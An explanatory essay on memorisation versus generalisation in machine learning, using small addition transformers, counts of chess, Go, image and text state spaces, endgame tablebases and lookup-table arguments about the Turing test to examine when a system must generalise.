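# Memorisation and generalisation in learning systems with enormous state spaces

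## Memorising, generalising and the argument from size

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs get their behaviour from examples instead of step-by-step instructions. *Memorisation* means storing information about particular training examples that does not help with any others. *Generalisation* means answering better than chance on cases that were not among the training examples. A chess program might memorise the right reply to one position and also generalise, using its training to choose good moves in positions that were not in its examples.

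It is hard to tell from outside whether a system is memorising or generalising, and people often decide by the size of the task. Chess, Go, photographs and written text present more possible situations than any machine could list. People therefore reason that a system that copes with them cannot have memorised the answers and must have generalised. This *argument from size* holds under one reading of "must" and fails under another.

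### States, examples and learners

A *state* is one complete situation that a learner may have to respond to, such as a board position, an image or the text so far. A task's *state space* is the set of all the states it can present, also called the *input space* when the task involves no sequence of moves. The *training set* is the collection of examples the learner works from, often states paired with correct answers. *Understanding Machine Learning*, a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, describes learning as a process that takes in training data and usually outputs another computer program that can perform the task. A learner in this sense is a procedure that turns examples into a rule.

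Their first machine example is a spam filter. One way to build it is to store every e-mail the user has marked as spam and bin a new e-mail only if it matches a stored one. This filter misses any spam that it has not already stored. Another way is to find words in the marked e-mails that tend to indicate spam, then look for those words in new e-mails. This filter can correctly classify an e-mail that nobody has sent before.

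Researchers tell memorising from generalising by holding back some examples as a *test set* and scoring the finished rule on them. The score measures generalisation only if the test set is fresh, meaning that it shares no states with the training set. The filter that stores e-mails, for example, would get full marks on the e-mails it had stored.

Most of the systems in dispute are *neural networks*, which are long calculations with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. A network takes the state as a list of numbers, multiplies them by parameters, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple fixed function, and repeats these steps over several layers to produce an answer. Training usually starts with random parameters and changes them a little at a time to reduce the error on some training examples. After training, the parameters are all the network keeps of those examples. Anything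 it memorised is stored in the same list of numbers as what lets it generalise, and just looking at the numbers does not show how to separate the two.

### A table and a rule for addition

Adding two one-digit numbers is a task with 100 states, because each number can take ten values. A child can learn all 100 answers by heart. A *lookup table* similarly stores a separate entry for each state, and it gives no answer for a state without an entry. A table with all 100 entries does this task perfectly without generalising.

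Adding two ten-digit numbers involves 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁰ possible states. A machine writing a billion entries a second would take about 3,200 years to fill a table with all the answers. Yet children learn a method in primary school that handles every one of these sums. They line up the digits, add each column and carry the one. The method still relies on 100 memorised one-digit sums, but it reuses them in every column and so produces 10²⁰ correct answers from 100 facts.

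Even very small neural networks can learn to add long numbers. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 per cent accuracy on 10,000 random pairs kept out of training. A *transformer* is the type of network behind current language models. It reads a row of symbols and produces the next one, in this case the next digit of the sum. In the standings of April 2026, the smallest trained network had 62 parameters and got all 10,000 pairs right. Even at 64 bits each, its parameters hold only 3,968 bits, enough to store the answers to about 113 such sums, so the network cannot be a lookup table.

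The parameter count makes the network look somewhat more impressive than it is, because the contest rules don't count the fixed numbers that mark each digit's position, and entrants designed their networks to suit addition. The test pairs come from a published random seed, so a careless entrant could train on them, but 62 parameters could not hold 10,000 memorised answers either.

### Tables and fitted functions in reinforcement learning

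*Reinforcement learning*, the family of methods behind many game-playing programs, illustrates when a table is enough. A program, the *agent*, acts, collects rewards and learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring in the long run. The simplest version stores these estimates in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, starts from a five-by-five grid with four possible moves, which makes 100 entries. After each move the agent corrects a single entry. This method is hard to improve on for small tasks. Watkins and Dayan (1992) showed that Q-learning, a standard method of this type, arrives at the correct values under suitable conditions, including sufficient exploration by the agent.

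The table soon becomes too large as the task tracks more quantities. Bista's example is a robot that tracks two quantities for position, two for velocity, one for battery level and one for the distance to an obstacle. If each is rounded to one of 20 levels and the robot has five possible actions, the table has 20⁶ × 5 = 320 million entries. With ten quantities it has about 5 × 10¹³. Correcting one entry also leaves all the others unchanged, so the agent has no sensible estimate for a state until it visits it, and in a task with many quantities it may never return to exactly the same state. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes the same two problems, that tables need impractical amounts of memory and waste experience.

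For large spaces, practitioners therefore replace the table with a function that has far fewer parameters than there are states, and fit the parameters to the agent's experience. Each parameter affects the estimates for many states, so what the agent learns in one state changes its estimates elsewhere. A table is the extreme case, with one parameter per entry and no sharing. It is the safer choice when the state space is small enough for one, because with shared parameters a correction that helps in one state can make estimates worse in another. Bista cites a counterexample that Baird published in 1995, in which even a simple fitted function diverges instead of settling on an answer.

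### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the argument from size runs as follows.

1. The possible states of the task are too many to list.
2. The learner's memory and its training data cover a minute part of them.
3. The learner still does well on fresh states.
4. A learner that had only stored cases would be at chance on a state it had not stored.
5. So the learner generalises.

Every step of the argument from size applies to the 62-parameter adder. There are 10²⁰ states, one for each pair of numbers to add. Even if the network trained on a billion random sums, it would have seen only about one pair in a hundred billion, and the odds that any of the 10,000 test pairs were among them would be about one in ten million. Yet the network gets all the test pairs right. A learner that had only stored sums could do no better on a new pair than to give the most common answer, 9,999,999,999, which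 is correct for one pair in ten billion. The test results are therefore enough to show that the network generalises, without examining its internals.

Size matters less here than the argument's name suggests. Premises 1 and 2 guarantee that the test states are new to the learner, but one can guarantee that in a tiny space too. If a learner trained on 80 of the 100 one-digit sums gets the other 20 right, it has generalised, even though a table of 100 entries would cover the whole task. Conversely, a huge space doesn't guarantee new test states if the same few states keep recurring, as they do in chess openings.

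In premise 4, "chance" has to mean the score of the best fixed answer, the one a program could give without looking at the state. For example, the filter that stores e-mails sends every unfamiliar one to the inbox. If 90% of unfamiliar e-mails are legitimate, the filter will classify 90% of new e-mails correctly without any information about them.

The conclusion also does not follow from premise 3, because some programs do well on new states without having learned anything. AdderBoard has a separate category for networks whose parameters the entrant worked out from the rules of arithmetic. The smallest of these had 10 parameters in April, and *Infinity Machine* (2026), a paper on an AI research agent, reports a design with 5 that passed all 10,010 checks. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, looked ahead and scored the positions it reached. Plaat's *Learning to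 Play* (2020) traces this architecture to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue's good moves in new positions are not evidence that it generalised from examples. For a system that combines learning and search, one has to find out how much of its success comes from the learned part.

### Two readings of "must generalise"

"A learner in a huge space must generalise" can be read as a condition for success, meaning that no learner does well on fresh states in such a space unless it generalises. The five lines above support this claim, which is almost true by the definition of generalisation. The harder task is to check that the states were fresh, that the score beat chance and that the score came from learning.

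The argument from size does not show that a learner in a huge space will end up generalising, only that it must do so to succeed. Similarly, a candidate must speak French to pass an oral exam in French, but many who take the exam do not speak it. A filter that stores e-mails keeps storing them even though there are far too many possible e-mails to list. The size of the space explains why the filter fails on new spam, but does not improve the filter.

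*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview essay, describes a finding by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues that neural networks of a kind that recognised photographs well could also memorise photographs with entirely random labels, where there is no pattern to generalise from. The photographs came from the same vast input space in both cases.

AdderBoard is a milder example. Ten hand-set parameters are enough to represent addition, while the smallest network anyone had trained needed 62. Papailiopoulos's explanation is that a hand-built solution does not have to be one that training can discover. Several researchers also reported a sharp change in accuracy at around 800 parameters. Later entrants got well below that threshold by using other designs and training schedules, although the task still covered the same 10²⁰ sums.

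A prediction therefore needs a further premise about which rule the learner tends to settle on when several fit the training data equally well, and counting the possible states does not supply that premise. Whatever makes the learner favour one rule over the others is called *inductive bias*. The essay collects evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple rules that many examples share. If that evidence holds up, it would supply much of the premise.

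### Degrees of generalisation

Doing better than chance is easy. The simplest way is *nearest-neighbour prediction*, which means storing all the training examples and, for a fresh state, giving the answer that belongs to the most similar stored one. Suppose the store holds a million random ten-digit sums. For a fresh pair of numbers, the closest stored pair typically lies about five million away, so the predicted total is off by roughly that much. Totals average ten billion, so the error is about one part in two thousand. That is a very good estimate, but AdderBoard requires every digit to be right, and the method would score practically zero there.

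Nearest-neighbour prediction keeps every example it has met and generalises all the same, because the stored examples help with others. Premise 4 is therefore true of a lookup table and false of some learners that store all their cases. The difference lies in having a measure of similarity, and in whether that measure suits the task. (How many examples the method needs is a separate matter, and in spaces with many dimensions a serious one.)

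*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, treats memorisation as learning that involves little generalisation, but acknowledges that nobody has drawn a clear line between the two. It ranks tasks by how much generalisation they need, from repeating a fact from the training text (none) to imitating a person's writing style (some) to writing a new story (a lot). *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) gives a sharper definition for single examples, measuring how much the prediction on an example depends on whether that example was in the training set. Memorising is not always the worse option. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024) notes that a system should simply memorise that Paris is the capital of France, whereas proving theorems requires both memorised facts and generalisation.

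Success on fresh states does not show that the learner has found the correct rule. One trained AdderBoard network with 95 parameters scored 99.03 per cent, enough to qualify. It plainly generalises, but if the test pairs are typical, it gets about 10¹⁸ sums wrong. Even a perfect score on 10,000 random trials is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with a true error rate of up to 0.03 per cent, or 3 × 10¹⁶ sums. Random pairs also tend to miss the hard cases. A carry that starts in the last column and runs through all nine others occurs in about one pair in two billion. This is presumably why the contest's checking program adds ten edge cases, including the longest carries.

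Some learners generalise beyond their examples and gain nothing by it. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe an experiment in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where a mechanism delivered food at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. Each pigeon happened to be doing something when the food came, such as pecking or turning its head. It then did this more often, so it was more likely to be doing it at the next delivery, which reinforced the habit. The pigeons did more than memorise, because they applied a lesson to new occasions, but the lesson was false and did not improve their chances of being fed.

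*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* reports that when researchers rewrote familiar brainteasers to make their logic much simpler, language models often gave wrong answers that followed the memorised pattern. Nearest-neighbour prediction would fail in the same way if it judged similarity by wording, because a rewritten puzzle reads almost exactly like the original but has a different solution.

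## How many positions, images and texts there are

The argument from size starts from the premise that a task has too many possible states to list. One multiplication gave the count for the sum of two ten-digit numbers. Counting the positions in a board game is harder, because the rules exclude most arrangements of the pieces. Figures for chess range from under 10³⁸ to 10¹²⁰, depending on what the writer counted.

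### Games and positions

The largest of these figures is Claude Shannon's estimate of the number of possible chess games. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Shannon considered a machine that would play perfectly by following every line of play to its end. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black can go 30 × 30 = 900 ways, or roughly 10³. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs before one player resigns, which gives (10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰ possible games. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one game per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his own figures give about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years.

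A game here is a sequence of moves, and many sequences lead to the same position. After five moves by each player in chess, there are about 69 trillion possible games but only 85 billion different positions, so the average position can arise in about 800 ways. The gap is wider in the board game Go. A board of two by two points has 57 legal positions and 386,356,909,593 possible games (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016, *Combinatorics of Go*).

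A learner that has to choose a move needs an answer for each position, whatever the route to it, so the number of positions is what matters for premise 1. Some rules depend on the past, so Shannon's definition of a chess position includes whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, the last move, and how long it has been since the last capture or pawn move. In Go, a player may not recreate any earlier position, so a complete state would have to include every position so far. The usual counts leave out some or all of this history, so they understate the state space.

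### Counting chess positions

Shannon also considered a machine with a "dictionary" that gives the correct move for every position, which is a lookup table under another name. To size it he used the formula

64! / (32! × (8!)² × (2!)⁶).

The numerator is the number of ways to arrange 64 different things on 64 squares. The denominator corrects for counting identical-looking arrangements more than once. The position looks the same if you swap any of the 32 empty squares with each other, any of the eight white pawns, any of the eight black pawns, or the two pieces in any of the six pairs of rooks, knights and bishops. The result is 4.63 × 10⁴², which Shannon rounded to 10⁴³. The value of 3.7 × 10³⁴ sometimes given for this formula is an arithmetical error. Gourion (2022) recomputes the formula in *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams without promotion* and also gets 4.63 × 10⁴².

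The formula is rough. It assumes that all 32 pieces are still on the board, so it misses every position after a capture. It also ignores promotion, in which a pawn that reaches the far side becomes another piece, usually a queen. It also includes a great many positions that no game can reach. One of Gourion's examples has a white pawn on h3 while white pawns still stand on g2 and h2. Pawns only move forward, and a pawn can reach h3 only from those two squares, so the position is impossible. A *legal* position is one that some valid sequence of moves can produce, and proving that no such sequence exists can take pages of reasoning.

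The best current figure comes from the computer scientist John Tromp, who estimated the number of legal chess positions by sampling. Filling the squares at random would not work. Each square can be empty or hold one of 12 kinds of piece, which gives 13⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10⁷¹, arrangements. Fewer than one in 10²⁶ of these are legal, so no sample of a practical size would contain even one.

Tromp therefore first built a much smaller set of candidates, which contains every legal position along with many illegal ones. His program numbers these positions, about 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ in all, and can reconstruct any of them from its number. It determines whose turn it is, then how many pawns and promoted pieces each side has, then where the pawns stand, and finally where everything else goes, leaving out choices that the rules plainly forbid at each stage.

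In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, Tromp (2025) drew two million of these numbers at random. With help from others, above all Peter Österlund and his program Texel, he found for each position either a game that leads to it or a proof that none does. Of the two million, 112,754 were legal. After a small correction for positions that have more than one number, the legal share is 5.5 per cent of 8.7 × 10⁴⁵, or 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ positions. The margin of error is less than one per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

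### Legal and sensible positions

In the online discussion *On the number of chess positions*, Tromp accepts that the vast majority of legal positions "look weird", typically because several pawns have turned into extra rooks or knights. Someone who doubts premise 1 could reply that a chess program never has to deal with such positions, so the count should cover only those that might come up.

Gourion proved that there are fewer than 4 × 10³⁷ legal diagrams without promoted pieces. A *diagram* records what is on each of the 64 squares but not whose turn it is. If each diagram counts as two positions, one for each side to move, then at most about one legal position in six million has no promoted pieces.

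Most of his improvement on earlier bounds comes from the pawns. While all 32 pieces are on the board, no pawn can have left its file (its column), because pawns change files only by capturing. Each file therefore holds one white pawn with one black pawn ahead of it. The two can occupy the six available squares in 15 ways, so the eight files allow 15⁸, or about 2.6 billion, pawn arrangements. Without these restrictions, the 16 pawns could be arranged on the same squares in about 3 × 10¹⁶ ways. Gourion's program then works through the captures one by one, recording how each can change the order of pawns on the files.

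Leaving out promotions is a poor definition of "sensible", though. It excludes ordinary positions with a second queen, and Tromp says that most of the remaining positions still look strange. Tromp suspects that any definition of a plausible position would be arbitrary, exclude some positions from real games and still include many that nobody will ever see.

A cruder calculation avoids the problem of definition. Suppose only three moves are worth considering at each turn and a game lasts 80 turns, 40 for each player. There are then 3⁸⁰, or about 10³⁸, sensible games. The number of sensible positions may be much smaller, since different games share positions, but it would have to be more than twenty orders of magnitude smaller for anyone to list them all with present equipment.

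### Counting Go positions row by row

In Go, two players place black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. Each point is empty, black or white, so there are 3³⁶¹, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷², arrangements. Legality is much easier to check than in chess. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a *string*, and an arrangement is legal if every string touches at least one empty point, called a *liberty*. The two-by-two board has 81 arrangements. Sixteen are illegal because they have no empty point, and another eight because a stone is trapped between two stones of the other colour. The remaining 57 are legal.

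A five-by-five board already has 847 billion possible arrangements, and checking them one at a time becomes impractical on larger boards. Tromp and Gunnar Farnebäck counted the legal positions on the full board exactly, without listing them. Their method fills the board point by point and keeps track only of the edge of the filled part. If two partly filled boards have the same edge, the same continuations complete them legally, so the program can store a single count for both.

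A one-row board shows how this works. Only the last point matters, and it can be in one of three conditions: empty, a stone whose string has a liberty, or a stone whose string has none yet. An empty point can follow anything. After an empty point, a stone of either colour has a liberty. After a stone with a liberty, a stone of the same colour shares that liberty, while one of the other colour has none yet. After a stone with no liberty yet, the next stone must be the same colour, because the other colour would trap it. Applying these rules to the number of positions in each condition at one length gives the numbers for the next length.

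| Points filled | Last point empty | Last stone has a liberty | Last stone has none yet | Legal rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| 4 | 19 | 22 | 12 | 41 |

The number of legal rows is the sum of the "empty" and "has a liberty" columns. Extending the count from four points to five takes a few additions, even though the number of arrangements triples.

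On the full board the edge is 19 points long, and the program also has to record which stones along it still lack a liberty and which of those belong to the same string. This makes up to 363 billion kinds of edge, which is a heavy load for a computer but far fewer than 10¹⁷². *The Number of Legal Go Positions* (Tromp, 2016) describes the final run, which lasted from March to December 2015 and used over 250,000 hours of processor time. It found about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, or 1.2 per cent of all arrangements. Achim Flammenkamp had posted an estimate from random simulation in 1992 that was within 0.4 per cent of this count. That is some reassurance about the chess figure, which also rests on random sampling and which nobody has been able to check by an exact count.

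### Images and texts

No rule makes an image or a text illegal, so the count is the number of options for each place raised to the power of the number of places. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of a small icon, has 784 places with two options each, which gives 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible images. This is far more than the number of Go positions. With 256 shades of grey, the count rises to about 10¹⁸⁸⁸.

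Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and reads up to 1,024 of them at a time. It therefore has 50,257¹⁰²⁴, or about 10⁴⁸¹⁴, possible full-length inputs. Including all the shorter texts adds about one part in 50,000. Newer models accept much longer texts, and each extra token multiplies the count by the size of the vocabulary.

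Nearly all of these images are visual noise and nearly all of these texts are gibberish, so the objection about sensible positions applies even more strongly here. But there are also too many sensible images and texts to list. Flipping any ten of the 784 pixels in a clear image of a handwritten 7 leaves a slightly speckled 7 that most people could still read, and there are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose the ten pixels. If a writer had only two reasonable ways to continue after each token, there would still be 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, texts of GPT-2's full length.

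### Where listing has worked

Some games have few enough positions to list. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven upright columns of six places each and try to get four in a line. A column with *n* discs can look 2ⁿ ways, so a column has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 possible states, and seven columns have at most 127⁷, or about 5 × 10¹⁴. The true number of positions is lower, about 4.5 trillion, because the players alternate and the game stops at the first line of four. Computers have *strongly solved* Connect Four, meaning the best result is known for every legal position.

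For chess, such lists exist only for the end of the game. An *endgame tablebase* stores the outcome of every position with a few pieces left. Programmers build it by starting from the final positions and working backwards, the procedure that Shannon described for the whole game. According to revoof's announcement on the chess site Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free tablebase for up to seven pieces, including kings. It takes up 18.4 terabytes. In one seven-piece position, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate, if we ignore the rule that declares a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

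Work on endgame tablebases has now reached eight pieces. Lichess' *Op1*, a post from February 2026, announced a partial eight-piece tablebase made with the endgame researcher Marc Bourzutschky. It covers a large subset of the endings that matter in practice and takes up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes). A complete set would be far larger. In the forum post *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (2026), the programmer of a new generator expects the largest individual files to need around 5 terabytes each after compression.

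*Tablebase suggestion* (syzygy, 2026) quotes Kirill Kryukov's figure for the largest eight-piece ending, a single combination of pieces with 87,076,702,767,652 positions. That is about one part in 5 × 10³⁰ of all legal chess positions. Adding one piece at a time will not extend tablebases from eight pieces to the full 32.

A program that plays well may also gain little from such a list. In the thread where syzygy was writing, another contributor posted the results of 50,000 fast games between two copies of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Only one copy could consult the six-piece tablebases, and it scored 50.18 per cent, which is within the margin of error of an even result. Stockfish evidently handles most of these endings well enough without the tablebases.

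Checkers (draughts on the 64-square board), by contrast, was solved without a complete list of its roughly 5 × 10²⁰ positions. In 2007, after some 16 years of work, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the game ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. They combined tables of endings with a search forward from the start of the game. They could skip most positions because proving that a player can avoid losing requires considering every move by the opponent but only one good reply to each.

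The result is a *weak* solution, which gives a perfect strategy from the opening position but not an answer for every position. At best, the same shortcut would cut Shannon's count for chess from 10¹²⁰ to roughly 10⁶⁰, which is still far too large to search.

### Large spaces with short rules

Premise 1 is therefore true of chess, Go, images and text by a wide margin, even after generously excluding positions and inputs that would never come up. A complete list is impossible. These tasks are not necessarily hard, though, because a short rule can cover a huge space, as the rule for column addition does.

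Shannon's example is Nim, a game in which players take turns removing any number of matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player can find out who is winning by writing the size of each pile in binary, one under another, and counting the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play; otherwise that player can win. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the binary numbers are 011, 100 and 101. Only the middle column has an odd count, and removing two matches from the pile of 3 makes it even. With 100 piles of up to 999 matches each, Nim has 10³⁰⁰ positions, far more than Go, and the same rule gives perfect play in all of them. Shannon mentions that somebody had already built a machine that played perfectly.

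Some tasks can be solved with either a list or a rule. A king and a rook against a lone king can stand on the chessboard in at most 64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 ways, and a modern computer can easily store a table of them all. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that could force checkmate in this ending using explicit rules instead of a table.

The size of a state space can change while the task stays the same. Doubling the resolution of a 28-by-28 black-and-white image to 56 by 56 raises the number of possible images from 10²³⁶ to 10⁹⁴⁴, but does not make a handwritten 7 harder to recognise.

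Chess has no known rule as short and exact as the one for Nim, and Shannon thought it probably never would, because the rules of the game are too arbitrary and complicated. He offered an approximate rule that counts a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, then makes small adjustments for weak pawns and the number of moves available. The formula is often wrong about who is winning, particularly during an exchange of pieces, but it fits on two lines and gives a score to each of the 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions.

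## Whether a giant lookup table could do the job

Shannon's chess "dictionary" would play perfectly if anyone could build it. Since the 1950s, philosophers and computer scientists have debated a similar machine that would hold a conversation by looking up every reply in a table. They have mostly argued about whether it would be intelligent, but they have also worked out how big a table can physically get and what happens when somebody tries to shrink it.

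### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the judge can't, the machine passes what people now call the *Turing test*.

In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out a problem with the Turing test. In principle, a machine could store a reply to everything a judge might type at any point in a conversation. It would pass the test by looking up each reply, without doing anything we would ordinarily call thinking.

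In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass a Turing test by looking up its replies. If the test lasts an hour, a typist can enter only finitely many strings of sentences. Some of these strings read as conversations in which one side always replies sensibly, and a very large, well-funded team could in principle list them all. To keep the personality consistent, the team might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

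When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up.

Block also describes a more compact version that stores a tree. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark. Below that reply, the tree branches for everything the judge might type next, and each branch again holds one reply. Conversations that start the same way share part of the tree, so the programmers write each shared opening only once. The state in both versions is the whole conversation so far.

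### Possible in principle

Block argues against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, no matter how the system produces its responses.

1. If the capacity to respond sensibly is enough for intelligence, then every machine with that capacity is intelligent.
2. A machine that only looks up stored conversations could have that capacity.
3. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
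4. So the capacity is not enough, and intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

In support of premise 3, Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares the machine to Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other. Nobody who knew the method would take the games as evidence of Jones's talent.

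The machine does not generalise either, because a complete table leaves no fresh states.

One objection is that the table would be too big. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and colleagues that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, so the list would need (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree, which stores only one reply to each sentence the judge might type, is smaller but still too big. If the judge types half the sentences, it has (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ paths.

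Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and such a claim has to hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones. He adds that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes could fit into a space the size of a human head.

The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, answers that Turing never offered a definition of thinking. Copeland argues that Turing needed to claim only that whatever passes the test in the actual world thinks, so a table that cannot exist in the actual world is not a counterexample. He finds a hint of Turing's view in a 1952 discussion, in which the mathematician Max Newman remarked that it would take an hour or two to write a program that analysed chess to the end, and thousands of millions of years to run it. Turing replied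 that all the real technical difficulty lay in this "time factor".

The argument from size is also about the actual world, so an imaginary machine with infinitely divisible tape doesn't affect it. One can accept Block's argument in full and still hold that no real system converses well by looking up whole conversations.

### How much a physical store could hold

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a test a real table could pass. His formula is

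longest test in seconds = log₂(storage in bits) ÷ bits of conversation per second.

Each bit of information in a conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, so there are 2ⁿ conversations of *n* bits. If a lookup table needs at least one bit of storage for each, a table of *S* bits can cover conversations of at most log₂ *S* bits.

Shieber assumes that conversation runs at 200 words a minute, with five characters a word and one bit of information per character, which comes to 16.7 bits per second. A character carries so little information because English is predictable. Published work puts the upper bound at 1.75 bits per character, and Shieber's lower figure allows the table to sustain a longer conversation.

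Even more generously, he allows one bit of storage in every *Planck volume*, a cube with sides of about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, far smaller than an atomic nucleus. A store the size of the universe would then hold about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 610, and dividing it by 16.7 gives just under 37 seconds.

A lookup table that large would be useless in practice, because a signal from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. For a reply to arrive before the test ends, the table's radius can be no greater than the distance light travels during the test. A smaller table can only cover a shorter test, which requires a still smaller table, and the calculation settles at a test of about 27 seconds.

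| Store | Longest test |
|---|---|
| Size of the universe, ignoring signal delay | 36.6 seconds |
| Largest store that signals can cross in time | 27.1 seconds |
| One light-second in radius | 26.2 seconds |
| Size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| One mile in radius | 23.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius, at a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

Every row except the last assumes one bit per Planck volume. The last row uses a density that Shieber calls slightly more reasonable. About 19 words fit in 5.6 seconds. In a 2015 blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, Shieber describes a test of a few seconds as "no Turing Test at all".

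The times vary so little because each extra second of conversation requires about 100,000 times as much storage. Shieber's calculation overstates the storage capacity by a factor of about 18 because of an error in converting the Planck length, but correcting the error shortens the longest test by only a quarter of a second. Some work in quantum gravity suggests that the capacity of a region depends on its surface area instead of its volume. If so, Shieber's limit falls from 27 seconds to 18.

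How fast people talk also makes little difference. With Block's figure of 10¹⁵ sensible sentences, the universe-sized store could hold every conversation of 12 sentences, but his hour-long test has 100. If the machine's replies needed no entries of their own, as in Block's tree, the 12-sentence limit would roughly double.

Shieber's bound assumes that each conversation is compressed and stored separately, with no storage shared between them. Counting one bit per character already allows for very good compression of each conversation, since it ignores nearly all strings of letters that are not plausible English. His result rules out storing conversations separately, but not a much smaller machine that gives the same replies by reusing what it stores. A human brain evidently manages an hour's conversation, and it is far less than a mile across.

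A chess table with two bytes for each of the 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions would take up about five times the volume of the Sun at a density of one terabit per cubic centimetre. Nobody could build it, but its size breaks no law of physics. A table for Go would fit into the universe only at something like Shieber's extreme density. A table for the 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels would not fit even at that density.

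### From a few questions to the whole space

A judge can try only a handful of the possible conversations, but Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, uses a sampling argument to show that a good result can still be evidence about the rest. Suppose an examiner picks *k* inputs at random and the machine handles at least three-quarters of them correctly. If the machine could handle fewer than half of all possible inputs, the probability of such a good result would be below e^(−*k*/16), which is about one in 500 for 100 inputs and one in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

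The size of the space does not appear in this formula, so a thousand random questions are as informative about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations as about a million. Shieber applies the argument from size to conversation by combining this sampling argument with the limit on storage. A machine that passes a long enough test can very probably respond sensibly to far more conversations than it could have stored, so it must produce its replies some other way.

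The argument's weak point is that it relies on a random sample, while judges do not choose their remarks evenly from everything a person could type. Many will begin with "Hello" or ask about the weather, so a machine that had stored only the most common exchanges would score much better with judges than on a random sample.

### Where a table becomes a rule

The computer scientist Hector Levesque gives an example with exact numbers in *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (2009), a paper for the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI. He adapts the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a book of instructions. Searle argues that the person could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese.

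In Levesque's "summation room", a person who does not know how to add must add twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that listed every case would need (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries, too many even for Shieber's universe-sized store. A short book could instead explain how to add digits in columns and carry, but a person who memorised that book and followed it would have learned to add. So no book could let someone get the sums right without learning anything about addition.

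Some books fall between these extremes. To add two ten-digit numbers, a reader could split them into blocks of digits, look up the sum of each pair of blocks and carry between them. Larger blocks need a bigger table but fewer steps. Suppose a learner already knows how to split and carry, and is shown random worked sums. The last column below gives the average number of sums the learner would have to see before every table entry had come up at least once.

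| Digits per block | Entries in the table | Look-ups per sum | Worked sums needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 1 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 2 | 10¹¹ |
| 2 | 10,000 | 5 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 50 |

Picking one row as the point where the table becomes a rule would be arbitrary, but generalisation begins as soon as there is more than one block. With a single block of ten digits, each entry answers only one sum. If the blocks have five digits, each entry is useful in about 20 billion sums, so a learner that has filled in its table can answer sums it has never seen. Shrinking the table further increases this reuse and reduces the number of examples the learner needs.

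All four methods give the same answers to all 10²⁰ sums, so nobody could tell from the answers alone whether a learner had trained on every sum or on only 50. To decide whether a learner generalises, we need to know what it trained on as well as what it can do.

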